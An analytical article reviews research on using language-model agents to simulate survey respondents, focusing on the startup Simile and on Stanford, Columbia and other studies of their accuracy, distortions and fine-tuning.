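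|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political ideology | 7.9 | 6.9 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Education | 6.9 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Family income | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Religious attendance | 2.7 | 4.8 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Race | 1.8 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Gender | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.4 |

In the first version, Park and colleagues wrote that interviews reduced both the ideological and racial gaps. In the revision, interviews alone reduced the ideological gap by only about one point, which could be due to chance, and the racial gap was larger with interviews than with demographics. Adding survey answers reduced the ideological gap, and all three richer kinds of agent had clearly smaller gaps by education.

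A small gap between groups is not worth much if the agents are equally inaccurate for everyone. The interview agents' lead of 9 points was large enough that they predicted even their worst racial group more accurately than the demographic agents predicted their best. Part of each gap also comes from inconsistency in people's own answers. Participants without a high school diploma and those with family incomes under $10,000 had the least accurate agents, and they also changed their own answers most over the two weeks. The estimate for participants without a diploma is uncertain because there were only about 24 of them among the 1,052 participants.

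People who stayed in the study were easier to predict than people who left. The researchers built agents of 415 participants who completed the interview but had no recorded second round of answers. With both interview and survey data, these agents were right 68.3 percent of the time, 4.5 points below the agents in the main sample. Their advantage over demographic agents was about the same, at 11.8 points. Simile's customers will presumably want to know about inattentive and impatient people too, so the lower figure may be more realistic for them.

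### The founders' stake and outside tests

Three of the paper's authors, Park, Liang and Bernstein, founded Simile, and a fourth, the sociologist Robb Willer, holds equity in it. A fifth, Jonne Kamphorst, cofounded Prior Foundry, another company that simulates populations. Park and colleagues declare these interests and say they designed the study, collected the data and ran the first analyses before either company existed, but made the revisions afterward.

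The conflict of interest is serious, but the researchers have made their work easy to check. They registered their main hypotheses and measures as data collection began, published their code, and listed corrections that made several of the original results look worse. A bigger problem for customers is that participants agreed only to academic use of their data, so Simile cannot sell these agents. Neither the study's 85 percent figure nor any later one measures the accuracy of what Simile does sell.

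*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) also found that agents do better with richer data. The researchers built agents of people aged 50 and over in France, Germany and Spain. Some agents had seven demographic facts about a person, and others had about 175 of that person's answers to a large European survey on aging. The researchers compared them on financial knowledge and on attitudes to saving, financial risk and the future. The demographic agents stayed too close to the average and answered too many knowledge questions correctly, with too few mistakes and "don't know" responses. The agents with survey answers had the same faults to a lesser degree. This paper has ties to the Stanford study. Bernstein and Kamphorst co-wrote both, and the insurer AXA, which led this paper, helped to fund the Stanford study.

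A group based mainly at Columbia University, which shares no authors with the Stanford team, got a more mixed result. It used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which more than 2,000 Americans answered over 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. The dataset's creators had built an agent, or "digital twin", of each person and reported that the twins predicted held-back answers with 72 percent accuracy. That was 88 percent of the participants' test-retest agreement, which seemed to confirm the Stanford figure.

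Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, then ran 19 further studies on the same people and their twins. Many of the questions were new, so the model could not have seen the results in training. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as how likely someone was to share an article or apply for a job. The researchers measured accuracy by closeness, not by exact matches:

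accuracy = 1 − (average distance between twin and person / width of the answer scale).

The twins scored 0.748. Dividing this by 0.817, the test-retest figure from the earlier tasks, gives a normalized accuracy of 0.92, which is higher than Stanford's 0.85. But random answers scored 0.629 on this measure, or 0.77 when normalized. More importantly, twins with the full set of personal data were not significantly more accurate than agents with 14 demographic facts.

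The personal data did help distinguish people from one another. Across the 164 outcomes, the average correlation between twins and people was about 0.2, which is low but higher than with demographics alone. On one outcome, a feeling of lacking control, the full data raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. The twins became much better at identifying who felt this more strongly than others, but barely better at giving each person's exact answer. That could be useful to a company deciding which customers to approach first, but less useful to one that needs to know what a particular customer would pay. The same 19 studies also found systematic distortions, which led the researchers to later call digital twins "funhouse mirrors".

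The two teams' results are not directly comparable, because a closeness score gives partial credit for near misses and leaves less room for personal data to show a benefit. The questions also differed in how closely they related to the data the agents had been given. An exploratory test by Park and colleagues suggests that this matters. Among 100 of their participants, GPT-4o agents with survey answers were right on 64.3 percent of GSS questions when they had the person's answers to related questions. When the researchers removed all the questions on the same subject, accuracy fell to 60.2 percent. They advise against collecting rich data that has little to do with the task, such as an interview about fashion for a study of exercise. For Simile's clients, this means that the further a question is from the original interview, the less useful the 69 percent GSS figure is as a guide to the agent's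 accuracy.

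## How simulated groups differ from real ones

Agents can be right about most people and still give a false picture of the group. In an invented example, 100 customers rate a new service from 1 (hate it) to 5 (love it). For every customer who answers 3, the agent also answers 3. Half of the other agents give the same answer as their customer, and the rest answer 3.

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
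|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Agents | 5 | 10 | 70 | 10 | 5 |

Seventy of the 100 agents are right, about the same share as the interview agents achieved on the GSS, and the average rating is 3 in both rows. But the agents' standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average, is 0.77, compared with 1.10 for the people. A company looking for customers who love the service would count 5 instead of 10, an error that the accuracy score doesn't reveal.

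### The eight distortions

Park and colleagues checked their agents for eight distortions that earlier researchers had reported. The table compares demographic agents with combined agents, whose prompts included both the interview and the survey answers. The last column shows what share of the gap between demographic agents and people disappears with combined agents.

| Distortion | Measure | Demographic agents | Combined agents | People | Gap closed |
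|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased averages | Error in a question's average, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Compressed variance | Spread of answers relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Wrong distributions | Distance from people's distribution, in steps on the answer scale | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Over-correlated answers | Average strength of correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
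| Collapse onto one dimension | Share of variation along the main axis | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 64% |
| Ideological sorting | Average strength of correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Inflated experimental effects | Median size relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
| Hyper-rationality | Excess lean toward the choice that earns most | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

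Combined agents close a median of 53.5 percent of the gaps, a large improvement on a poor starting point, but the remaining gaps still matter. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, an error of 0.16 standard deviations is 8 percentage points, more than twice the 3-point margin of error of a random sample of 1,000 people.

The distance in the third row is the average number of steps the agents' answers would have to move to match the people's distribution. In the invented example it is 0.4, because ten of the agents at 3 would have to move two steps and another twenty would have to move one.

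The next three rows concern how answers fit together. A real person's view on one subject is usually a weak guide to their view on another, with an average correlation of 0.12. Among demographic agents, the correlation is three times as high. The main axis is the weighted mix of questions along which respondents differ most. It captures 14 percent of the variation in people's answers but 43 percent of the variation among demographic agents, so the agents' disagreements are much closer to being a single disagreement. The agents made liberals too consistently liberal and conservatives too consistently conservative, but they had no overall political lean, since neither kind of agent was more than 0.03 standard deviations to the left or right of the participants.

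The problem occurs in more than one model. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared demographic agents running on 28 language models with respondents to the 2024 GSS on 52 attitude questions. The agents' attitudes were substantially more tightly linked than people's. Controlling for the traits in the prompt weakened the links far more for agents than for people, which suggests that those few traits accounted for much of the linkage in the agents. The agents also overemphasized the main dimension of disagreement and lacked the smaller ones. For example, a campaign looking for voters who want both higher taxes on the rich and tighter borders might find too few of them in such a simulation.

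A good score on one measure can be misleading. Agents given only a person's short self-description had an average correlation of 0.18 between questions, closer to the human figure than the combined agents' 0.21. But their answers had only 56 percent of the human spread and were the least accurate of all. Park and colleagues attribute the weak correlations to noise; agents that answered at random would have almost none.

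Hyper-rationality is the tendency to act more like a calculating economic actor than people do. For each of the five money games, Park and colleagues identified the choice that would have earned a player the most and measured how much more the agents favored it than people did. Neither richer data nor fine-tuning reduced the excess. Most of it comes from one game, in which players earn more by keeping their money out of a group fund. People contributed 74 percent and both kinds of agent contributed 56 percent, and this 18-point gap accounts for about 0.036 of each score.

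The agents were hardly rational elsewhere. When sending money to a stranger would have earned them more on average, they sent less than people did, an error the measure does not count. When exploiting a partner would have earned them more, 98 percent of demographic agents cooperated, compared with 64 percent of people. A better explanation is that agents stay close to the model's default behavior. With no information about anyone, the model sent half its money, contributed half and always cooperated. Rich data lowered cooperation to 70 percent but hardly changed the amounts sent and contributed.

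### Experiments with exaggerated results

The seventh row comes from five published experiments that both the participants and their agents completed. The size of a treatment effect is

d = (average with the treatment − average without it) / standard deviation within the groups.

| Subject of the experiment | People | Demographic agents | Combined agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived intent and the judgment of harm | 0.41 | 2.52 | 0.81 |
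| Feelings about unfair treatment | 0.37 | 5.61 | 2.71 |
| Outsiders intervening in a conflict | 0.90 | 7.38 | 5.18 |
| Dehumanization and willingness to harm | 0.04 | 0.23 | −0.06 |
| Power and trust | 0.33 | 32.37 | 1.62 |

d is inflated because agents in the same group answer too much alike, which makes the denominator too small, and because they react too strongly to the treatment, which makes the numerator too large. Park and colleagues attribute 37 percent of the combined agents' inflation to the narrow spread of answers and the rest to overreaction. For demographic agents, the narrow spread accounts for 54 percent. The most extreme case is the experiment on power and trust, in which all 513 demographic agents in one group chose the same option, compared with only 1 of 539 in the other. Because answers barely varied within either group, d rose to 32.

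The combined agents did much better at telling large effects from small ones. Their five effects correlate at 0.92 with people's, though with so few experiments the 95 percent interval for that correlation runs from 0.22 to 0.99. Like people, they showed no clear effect of dehumanization, while demographic agents showed a significant one. The combined agents got the largest and smallest effects right but put the middle three in a different order, a minor error because those three were nearly equal among people.

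A researcher who used such a simulation to plan a real study would recruit far too few people. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect at the usual threshold of significance, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

participants. Since d is squared, exaggerating it fivefold shrinks the recommended sample about 25-fold. For the experiment on power and trust, the real effect calls for 145 people per group, but the combined agents' effect calls for only 8 (a few more than the formula gives, because very small groups need a correction). A study with 8 people per group would have roughly a one in ten chance of detecting the real effect. The researcher would probably conclude, wrongly, that power makes no difference to trust.

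Effects within subgroups were even less dependable. Park and colleagues made 30 comparisons, such as whether a treatment affected women more than men or Democrats more than Republicans. Among the participants, 2 of the 30 differences were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. Among the combined agents, 12 were significant, and 11 of those were not significant among the participants. Some of the 11 may be real differences that the sample of participants was too small to detect, but a customer could not tell which. This matters for Simile because its customers want large agent banks mainly to study subgroups.

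### Funhouse mirrors

The Columbia-led mega-study found an average correlation of only about 0.20 between digital twins and the people they simulated. Its 19 studies covered 1,784 people, whose twins ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) examined the results to find out how the twins went wrong. This analysis was exploratory, whereas the main comparison was preregistered, with plans filed in advance.

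The first of their five distortions is insufficient individuation, meaning that the twins differed too little from one another. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their averages were also off by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from asking only about ten people.

They also found that the twins stereotyped people. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, a news release on the paper's publication in *Science Advances*, described this as answering as "an average 'woman' rather than an individual woman". On average, a twin's answers were closer to those of an agent given only the person's demographics than to the person's own. With all answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average difference was 0.132 from the demographics-only agent, 0.175 from a generic agent with no personal information, and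 0.252 from the person.

The last comparison is a stricter test of the twins than it looks, because people's own answers can change when they are asked the same question again. On earlier tasks, participants' repeated answers differed by about 0.18 on the same scale. Even a perfect twin's answers might therefore differ more from its person's than these twins' answers did from the generic agent's.

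The third distortion is representation bias, meaning that twins were more accurate for some groups, particularly people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. The fourth is a set of ideological biases. Twins were more likely than people to say that others are fair and can be trusted. Yet when they rated the creativity of ideas, they marked ideas down for coming from humans. They were also more accepting of hiring by algorithm and less bothered by targeted advertising, so a technology company that tests a product on them may get overly favorable results.

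The fifth difference is hyper-rationality, which here includes knowing too much. Twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly even when the people they were modeled on did not. They also failed to reproduce some known quirks of human choice, unless the quirk was famous. For example, people tend to stay with whatever option they already have. Twins showed this default effect strongly in a classic experiment but not in a new one designed for the study. Peng and colleagues think the model had probably learned the classic result from its training text. If so, a simulation can pass a test based on published research and still fail on a new product.

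Users cannot easily correct for these errors by intuition. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mostly scholars and managers, to predict the results of five experiments. The effects on real people fell within the 95 percent range of the predictions in all five experiments, but the effects on twins did so in only two.

Newer models, including GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, did not solve the problem, and the highest average correlation in any version was 0.232. This may be partly because hundreds of answers about personality, reasoning and economic preferences contain little information about who would share a particular news article. Even a conventional statistical model that learned from up to 650 other participants' answers to the question it was predicting stayed below 0.29.

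### The reply from Stanford

In their revision, Park and colleagues applied the Columbia benchmarks to their own agents. They also ran a generic agent with no personal information. They counted how often each kind of agent gave the same GSS answer as the person it simulated, the generic agent, and that person's demographic agent.

| Source of the answers | Matches the person | Matches the generic agent | Matches the demographic agent |
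|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 61% | 75% | – |
| Self-description | 60% | 79% | 75% |
| Interview and survey answers | 73% | 64% | 69% |
| The same people two weeks later | 80% | 57% | 60% |

Agents with thin prompts reproduced the Columbia result, since they resembled the generic agent more than the person. The combined agents matched the person more often than they matched either the generic agent or the demographic agent. They needed both sources of data to do better than the demographic stereotype, since agents with only the interview or only the survey answers still matched the demographic agent about 3 points more often than they matched the person. The bottom row shows that people fit their stereotype only 60 percent of the time. The combined agents fit it 69 percent of the time, so even they are too stereotypical.

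The combined agents had smaller accuracy gaps by education and income, and they did not overstate confidence in science. They were still slightly too positive about whether people are fair, helpful and trustworthy.

These results show that a twin doesn't have to be a stereotype, but they don't overturn the Columbia findings. The Columbia twins were also built from rich data, but the Stanford agents had interview data as well, ran on a newer model and were mostly asked questions closer to what their prompts contained. Any of these differences could explain the better result.

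### Why the agents behave this way

Some of the narrowing is a mathematical consequence of guessing well. The variation in a group's answers has two parts:

total variance = variance between profiles + variance within profiles.

The agents that best predict individuals do not make the most realistic group. A profile is everything the prompt says about a person. People with identical profiles still disagree, but agents that always give the most likely answer for that profile will all agree. Suppose 100 people have the same profile and 60 of them support a policy. If every agent says yes, 60 percent of them match their person, but the simulation shows unanimous support. If each agent says yes with a probability of 0.6, the group will split about 60 to 40, but only about 52 percent of the agents (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) will match their person.

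Park and colleagues measured this effect with decision trees, a statistical method that uses no language model. Trees that learned from other participants' answers produced 85 percent of the human spread, about the same as the combined agents' 87 percent. Their correlations between questions were 1.45 times as strong as people's, compared with 1.74 times for the combined agents. Ordinary best guessing can account for nearly all of the combined agents' lost spread and more than half of their excess correlation. Demographic agents had a narrower spread than the trees, but the trees also used survey answers, so this comparison does not show that the language model caused the narrower spread.

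One possible partial remedy is to draw answers at random from the probabilities the agents assign to them. When the researchers had the combined agents state a probability for every possible answer, the probabilities matched how often people actually gave those answers. Random draws should therefore restore much of the missing spread, but they would make predictions of individuals' answers somewhat less accurate.

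In one study, models removed the differences among similar people, as best guessing would, but they also exaggerated the differences between kinds of people. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, used two 2025 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, to build agents of 14,000 people in 28 countries from profiles of their answers to the European Social Survey. They then compared the agents with the people on 15 questions about attitudes. The profiles accounted for 19 percent of the variance in people's answers, so a perfect best guesser would reproduce only that 19 percent. Differences between profiles produced variation equal to 62 percent of the human variance with Gemini and 47 percent with GPT-5-mini.

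The two errors can hide each other. The same figures imply that Gemini's answers had about 89 percent of the total human variance, so a check of the overall spread would have shown little wrong. Running the agents repeatedly did not restore the missing individual differences, since the variation between runs was only 12 percent of the variation among people that the profile doesn't explain.

Suchecki and Florès also tested which parts of the profile affected the answers. Personal values accounted for over half of the predictable variation in Gemini's answers and about 70 percent in GPT-5-mini's, compared with about a third in people's. When the researchers hid the most influential trait for a question, the next most influential took its place in 13 of 15 cases. The agents behaved as if they were applying a simple rule to a few clues, though this describes their answers, not how the models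 compute them.

Researchers do not yet know what causes these habits. Peng and colleagues suggest that the twins inherit their ideological biases and hyper-rationality from the underlying model, and that groups with less accurate twins may appear less often in its training data, but they tested neither idea. A commonly suspected cause is the part of a model's assistant training that rewards answers people rate highly. Suchecki and Florès cite research in which such training made a model's output less diverse, but they caution that this does not prove it caused the narrowing in their agents.

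Better models will not necessarily fix the problem. In the Stanford study, the older GPT-4o lost little spread with demographic prompts, while Claude Opus 5.5 was more accurate but lost 30 percent of it.

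## Training a model to predict human behavior

Simile's founders believe simulating people requires a different kind of model. Park told Sequoia Capital that the large AI companies are building rational machines for problems with an objective answer, while people are often irrational and differ in their values and tastes. He argued that models keep getting better at objective problems as they grow, but their ability to simulate people has "sort of plateaued". Simile therefore wants to train a model that is "as human as possible" rather than superhuman.

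### Size, reasoning and assistant training

The broadest test of this argument comes from Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*. They combined 20 datasets of questions that people in more than 130 countries had answered, from opinion surveys to moral dilemmas and gambles, and had 45 models predict how the answers divided. They measured errors by total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of percentages. It equals the share of answers that would have to move to another option to make the two sets match. The score is

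score = 100 × (1 − model's TVD from people / uniform guess's TVD from people),

where a uniform guess gives every option the same share. Suppose 70 percent of people would divert a runaway train toward fewer victims. A uniform guess of 50 percent has a TVD of 0.20. A model that predicts 62 percent has a TVD of 0.08 and scores 60. (The benchmark averages the denominator over a whole dataset, because it would be zero for a question that divides people evenly.)

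The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Within each family, larger models generally did better, and each doubling in size brought roughly the same gain. Scores therefore kept rising with size, but each further gain required a larger increase in size than the last.

These results give some support to Park's distinction between objective problems and people. Across eight models, the scores correlated at 0.94 with a test of broad academic knowledge but only 0.48 with competition mathematics. Extra reasoning before answering did not help, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell slightly, from 40.8 to 39.5.

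Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after assistant training. The training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where most people agreed, but the benefit shrank as disagreement grew, and on the most divided questions the training made predictions worse. They argue that learning to predict text rewards a model for covering every answer people give, while assistant training rewards it for settling on the best one. Companies rarely pay for research on questions where everyone agrees, so this weakness affects the questions they care about most.

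The models in SimBench date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones have continued to improve, though progress looks slow and uneven. In the Stanford study, switching from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5 raised accuracy by about 4 points. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) gave two successive Claude models the national result for a survey question and had them predict the answers of particular groups. On one set of questions, the average TVD was 0.033 for Opus 5.5 and 0.037 for Opus 5. On another set, of familiar opinion surveys, the two were practically tied.

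### How the training works

Fine-tuning on human behavior starts with records of individual responses. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu et al., 2025) splits each record into a description of the person, the experimental condition, the question and the answer. In one example, a conservative, high-income Black woman aged 42 reads a headline about how few young adults have savings, then rates her worry about the American economy from 1 to 7. The prompt includes everything except her rating.

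The model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the training software computes a penalty:

loss = −log(probability of the answer the person gave).

The loss is 1.61 if the model gave her actual rating a probability of 0.2, and 0.92 if it gave it 0.4. The software works out which small changes to the model's parameters would reduce the loss, makes them and moves on to the next examples.

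This penalty encourages a model to get the split within a group right. Suppose 60 of 100 people with the same description say yes. If the model gives yes a probability of p, its average loss is

−0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p),

which is 1.85 at p = 0.99 and reaches its minimum of 0.67 at p = 0.6, the group's real split.

Kolluri and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization, using pairs of people who saw the same condition and answered differently. For each person, the method raises the probability of their own answer relative to the other person's. This trains the model to tell individuals apart, with less weight on the overall proportions of answers.

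A fair test needs answers that the model has not trained on, and its difficulty depends on how the researchers choose those answers. If they set aside answers at random, the model will have trained on the same people's other answers, including some to nearly identical questions. Setting aside every answer from certain people prevents this, but the model still learns from everyone else which answers to each question are popular. A customer with a new question has no existing answers for the model to train on, so setting aside whole studies matches that situation most closely.

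### New people, familiar questions

Park and colleagues divided their participants into five groups. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, a model whose parameters anyone can download, on four of the groups and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested on every group. The table shows how often each method matched participants' answers to the 150 GSS questions.

| Method | Data about each person | Accuracy |
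|---|---|---|
| Modal answer | None | 59.3% |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | Demographics | 62.2% |
| Qwen, prompted only | Interview and survey answers | 69.0% |
| Decision trees | Demographics and survey answers | 72.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, prompted only | Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | Interview and survey answers | 75.2% |
| The same people two weeks later | – | 79.5% |

Fine-tuning raised Qwen's score by 6 points when it had rich data, but replacing that data with demographics lowered the fine-tuned model's score by 13 points. The data about each person therefore mattered about twice as much as the training. The decision trees came within 3 points of the best result without using a language model or the interviews. A company that asks its customers the same questions every year could probably get most of the benefit from ordinary statistics. But a prompted model can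 also predict answers to a question that nobody has answered, for which the trees would have no training data.

The fine-tuned Qwen also closed a median of 69 percent of the gaps on the eight distortions, compared with 53.5 percent for the prompted Claude agents. It was no better at predicting personality, where its correlation with people's scores was 0.84 and Claude's was 0.86. It had the lowest average error of any method in the money games, at 0.24, but like the version trained on demographics, it predicted almost the same choice for everyone. Training also replaced the model's earlier bias with a tendency to overestimate people's generosity.

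### New studies

Kolluri and colleagues, including Park and Bernstein, set aside whole studies. Their data came from a program funded by the National Science Foundation that runs social scientists' experiments on representative samples of Americans. The data covered 210 experiments, 400,491 participants and 2.9 million responses. The resulting models, called SOCRATES, started from versions of Llama with 8 billion parameters and Qwen with 14 billion, both small by current standards.

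They rescaled every answer scale to run from 0 to 1, then measured how far the predicted answers would have to move along it to match people's. The table gives the best result for Llama in three tests of increasing difficulty.

| New to the model | Distance before training | Distance after training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| An experimental condition | 0.219 | 0.063 | 71% |
| A question | 0.224 | 0.114 | 49% |
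| A whole study | 0.219 | 0.153 | 30% |

Training helps less the more the test differs from the training data. Some of the improvement only brings Llama up to the level of a uniform guess, because the untrained model did worse than that in all three tests.

Qwen had the best result on new studies, a distance of 0.151, which was 13 percent lower than GPT-4o's 0.174. When GPT-4o's prompt included five people's responses to a similar question, its distance fell to 0.161, which reduced Qwen's lead to about 6 percent. Kolluri and colleagues did not include a conventional statistical model in the comparison.

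They describe Qwen's predictions as close to the real distributions because resampling the actual participants produced a distance of 0.125. This benchmark may be too lenient. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, resampling just ten people produces a distance of about 0.125, but the dataset averages nearly 500 responses for each combination of condition and question. Unless many combinations had very few respondents, Qwen's predictions have more room for improvement than the comparison suggests.

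Training on single answers made Qwen better at predicting groups but worse at predicting individuals. Its accuracy for individuals, measured with partial credit for near misses, fell from 72.9 to 69.5 percent. Training on pairs of people raised it to 74.0 percent but left the group distance at 0.181. A company would have to decide whether it needed to predict groups or individuals before training its model.

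The most practical result may be for pilot studies. After training on 10 percent of the participants in each study, a model predicted the other participants' individual answers with 75 percent accuracy, up from 71 percent, and more data improved accuracy only a little. The company would still need to run the experiment, but on far fewer people.

### Centaur

Marcel Binz and colleagues made a more ambitious claim for Centaur, which they published in *Nature* in 2025. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on more than 10 million choices made by 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. According to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), Binz's team calls Centaur a "foundation model of human cognition" and hopes to turn it into a unified theory of the mind. Training also brought the model's internal activity closer to patterns in human brain scans. But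 Centaur captured under 10 percent of the variation in people's behavior on some tasks and over 90 percent on others.

SimBench tested Centaur outside the laboratory tasks it had trained on. Centaur scored 8.5, better than the original Llama but about half the 16.6 of Llama's ordinary assistant version. Training on ten million choices from psychology experiments had not made it a good general simulator. Centaur kept more of the original model's ability to represent disagreement, while the assistant version did better on questions where people agreed.

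Calling such a model a theory also faces a more basic objection. Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology wrote about language models in general that a system that predicts human responses does not necessarily understand human behavior. Centaur might predict a gambler's choices from regularities in the experiments that play no part in the gambler's thinking. This may not matter to a company that only wants a forecast until conditions change. An explanation of why people choose as they do would then give much more reason to expect the forecast to hold than a record of past accuracy does.

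### A model of European populations

In his study, published in November 2026, Imam also presented his own model, trained on published statistics rather than individual responses. Imam founded Bineric AI, a Norwegian company developing a commercial simulation platform around the model. The training data contained more than 12 million sets of percentages from about 40 countries, each showing how one group had answered one question. The model starts from the national result and predicts how much a group, such as people in a certain age range, differs from it.

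Before training, Imam chose a statistical method for comparison. It predicts a group's result on a new question by adding the group's typical difference from the national result on earlier questions to the new national result. The test used 278 questions held back from training, nearly all from survey series that also appeared in the training data. The language model had an average TVD of 0.045, compared with 0.051 for the statistical method and 0.056 for using the national result for every group.

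On less familiar questions, the specialist model did worse than the general-purpose models, with a TVD of 0.047 compared with 0.033 for Opus 5.5. This counts against the view that frontier models are the wrong starting point, but doesn't refute it, because Imam's model is relatively small and a much larger specialist might do better.

Park told Sequoia Capital that Simile considers a TVD below 0.15 strong evidence for making a decision. On a yes-or-no question, that would allow a simulated result of 64 percent support when the true figure is 50. On Imam's held-back questions, a method that knew the national result but ignored every difference between groups would have met this standard comfortably on average. The threshold is therefore too loose for customers who want to compare groups, because meeting it doesn't show that the simulation has learned anything about them.

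### Predicting experiments

Simile wants a model that can predict the result of any randomized trial, and a general-purpose model can already do part of this without special training. *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar et al., 2026) tested GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to answer as people with various demographic profiles, some shown the treatment and some not. The predicted effect was the difference between the two groups' average answers.

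The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants. But GPT-4's training data could have included reports of these experiments, so the researchers separately analyzed studies that nobody had published or posted before that data ended. GPT-4 could not have memorized those results, and its predictions still correlated strongly with them. An earlier version of the work, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 overall and 0.90 for the unpublished studies. Robb Willer, who holds equity in Simile, co-wrote that version.

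This is strong evidence that GPT-4 did more than recall published findings. It could still have drawn on older experiments with similar treatments, so we cannot infer from this result how well it would predict the effects of a treatment unlike any in the literature.

A high correlation also doesn't show that the predicted effects are the right size. Bickley reported that GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Halving every prediction probably wouldn't fix this, because the amount of exaggeration can vary. The combined agents in the Stanford study inflated some effects far more than others.

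Ashokkumar and colleagues found lower correlations in a second collection of 15 megastudies, which are large studies that test many treatments at once. GPT-4 again did about as well as pooled forecasts, this time from experts. A megastudy resembles a company's choice among a dozen advertisements that differ only slightly. Combining the model's forecasts with human ones was more accurate than using either alone, which suggests that the model is more useful for supplementing human judgment than for replacing it.

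### What people say and what they do

Simile tries to address the limits of general-purpose models by training on different data. Park told Sequoia Capital that one model in training learns from a "huge repo" of randomized trials from the social sciences and from pricing studies. Simile is also talking to customers about training on their own records, and Park gave CVS, which has about 90 million customers, as an example.

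Park wants this data because of the say-do gap, the difference between what people say they will do and what they actually do. Someone may sincerely tell an interviewer that they would pay more for a greener detergent and then buy the cheap one. A model trained on what people write may predict the sincere answer instead of the purchase. Park believes that life stories can connect what people say to what they do, because an account of someone's hard decisions shows how their attitudes turn into behavior. Simile is training its AI interviewer to learn as much as possible about a person in as little time as possible.

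The gap shows up in SimBench, where models predicted stated opinions better than choices between gambles or responses to moral dilemmas. But the evidence for Park's remedy is weak so far. The Stanford interviews, which included life stories, did not improve predictions in the money games. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal people's values and how they see themselves, but may not show how those values affect their choices under different incentives. They propose adding questions in which people divide imaginary sums between themselves and others.

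Randomized trials won't necessarily close the gap either, because many social science trials measure what people say after a treatment. The outcomes in the SOCRATES data are mostly ratings and yes-or-no answers, and a typical question might be whether someone would buy a product. A model that predicted all of these answers perfectly might still not predict what people do. Pricing studies have the same problem if they ask about imaginary purchases, and Park did not say whether Simile's studies involve real ones.

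Purchase records show what people did, but they make it hard to tell why. If a pharmacy discounts cold medicine every winter, a model could attribute sales caused by flu season to the discount. Trials can separate the effect of the discount from that of the season because they assign the discount at random. The most useful training data would therefore come from trials that record actual purchases, but these are slower and more expensive to run than surveys.

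Two of Simile's founders helped to build SOCRATES. Kolluri and colleagues released the models, data and code, so SOCRATES shows the company's approach more concretely than its launch statement did.

### What "any situation" would require

To predict behavior in any situation, a model would have to be accurate for questions, settings and times unlike those in its training data. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a common shortcut, in which researchers check a simulation in a related setting and then trust it in the new one. It is hard to know which settings are related enough. SOCRATES was trained on 170 social science experiments, but its advantage still shrank sharply on 40 others from the same program.

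A trained model can do worse than no model when the setting changes. Imam tested an earlier version of his system on a transit operator's survey, which was unlike the surveys it was trained on. Using the national result for every group gave a TVD of 0.051, and the model's adjustments raised it to 0.062. Accuracy also varies across field experiments, which take place in ordinary life rather than in a questionnaire. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a test in which GPT-4 predicted the outcomes of 319 published field experiments with about 78 percent accuracy but did worse on studies about gender and those outside Western countries. Some of that accuracy may come from memorization, since the experiments were already published.

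Predicting newer surveys is difficult even when the questions stay the same. Imam tested his model on surveys conducted after the release of the language model it was built on, most of which repeated older questions. Its TVD was 0.046, while assuming that each group still differed from the national result by as much as it had last time gave a better score of 0.041. The newer Claude models did slightly better than that, at 0.037 to 0.039, though they too had the current national result in their prompts. None of these methods had to predict how national opinion would change.

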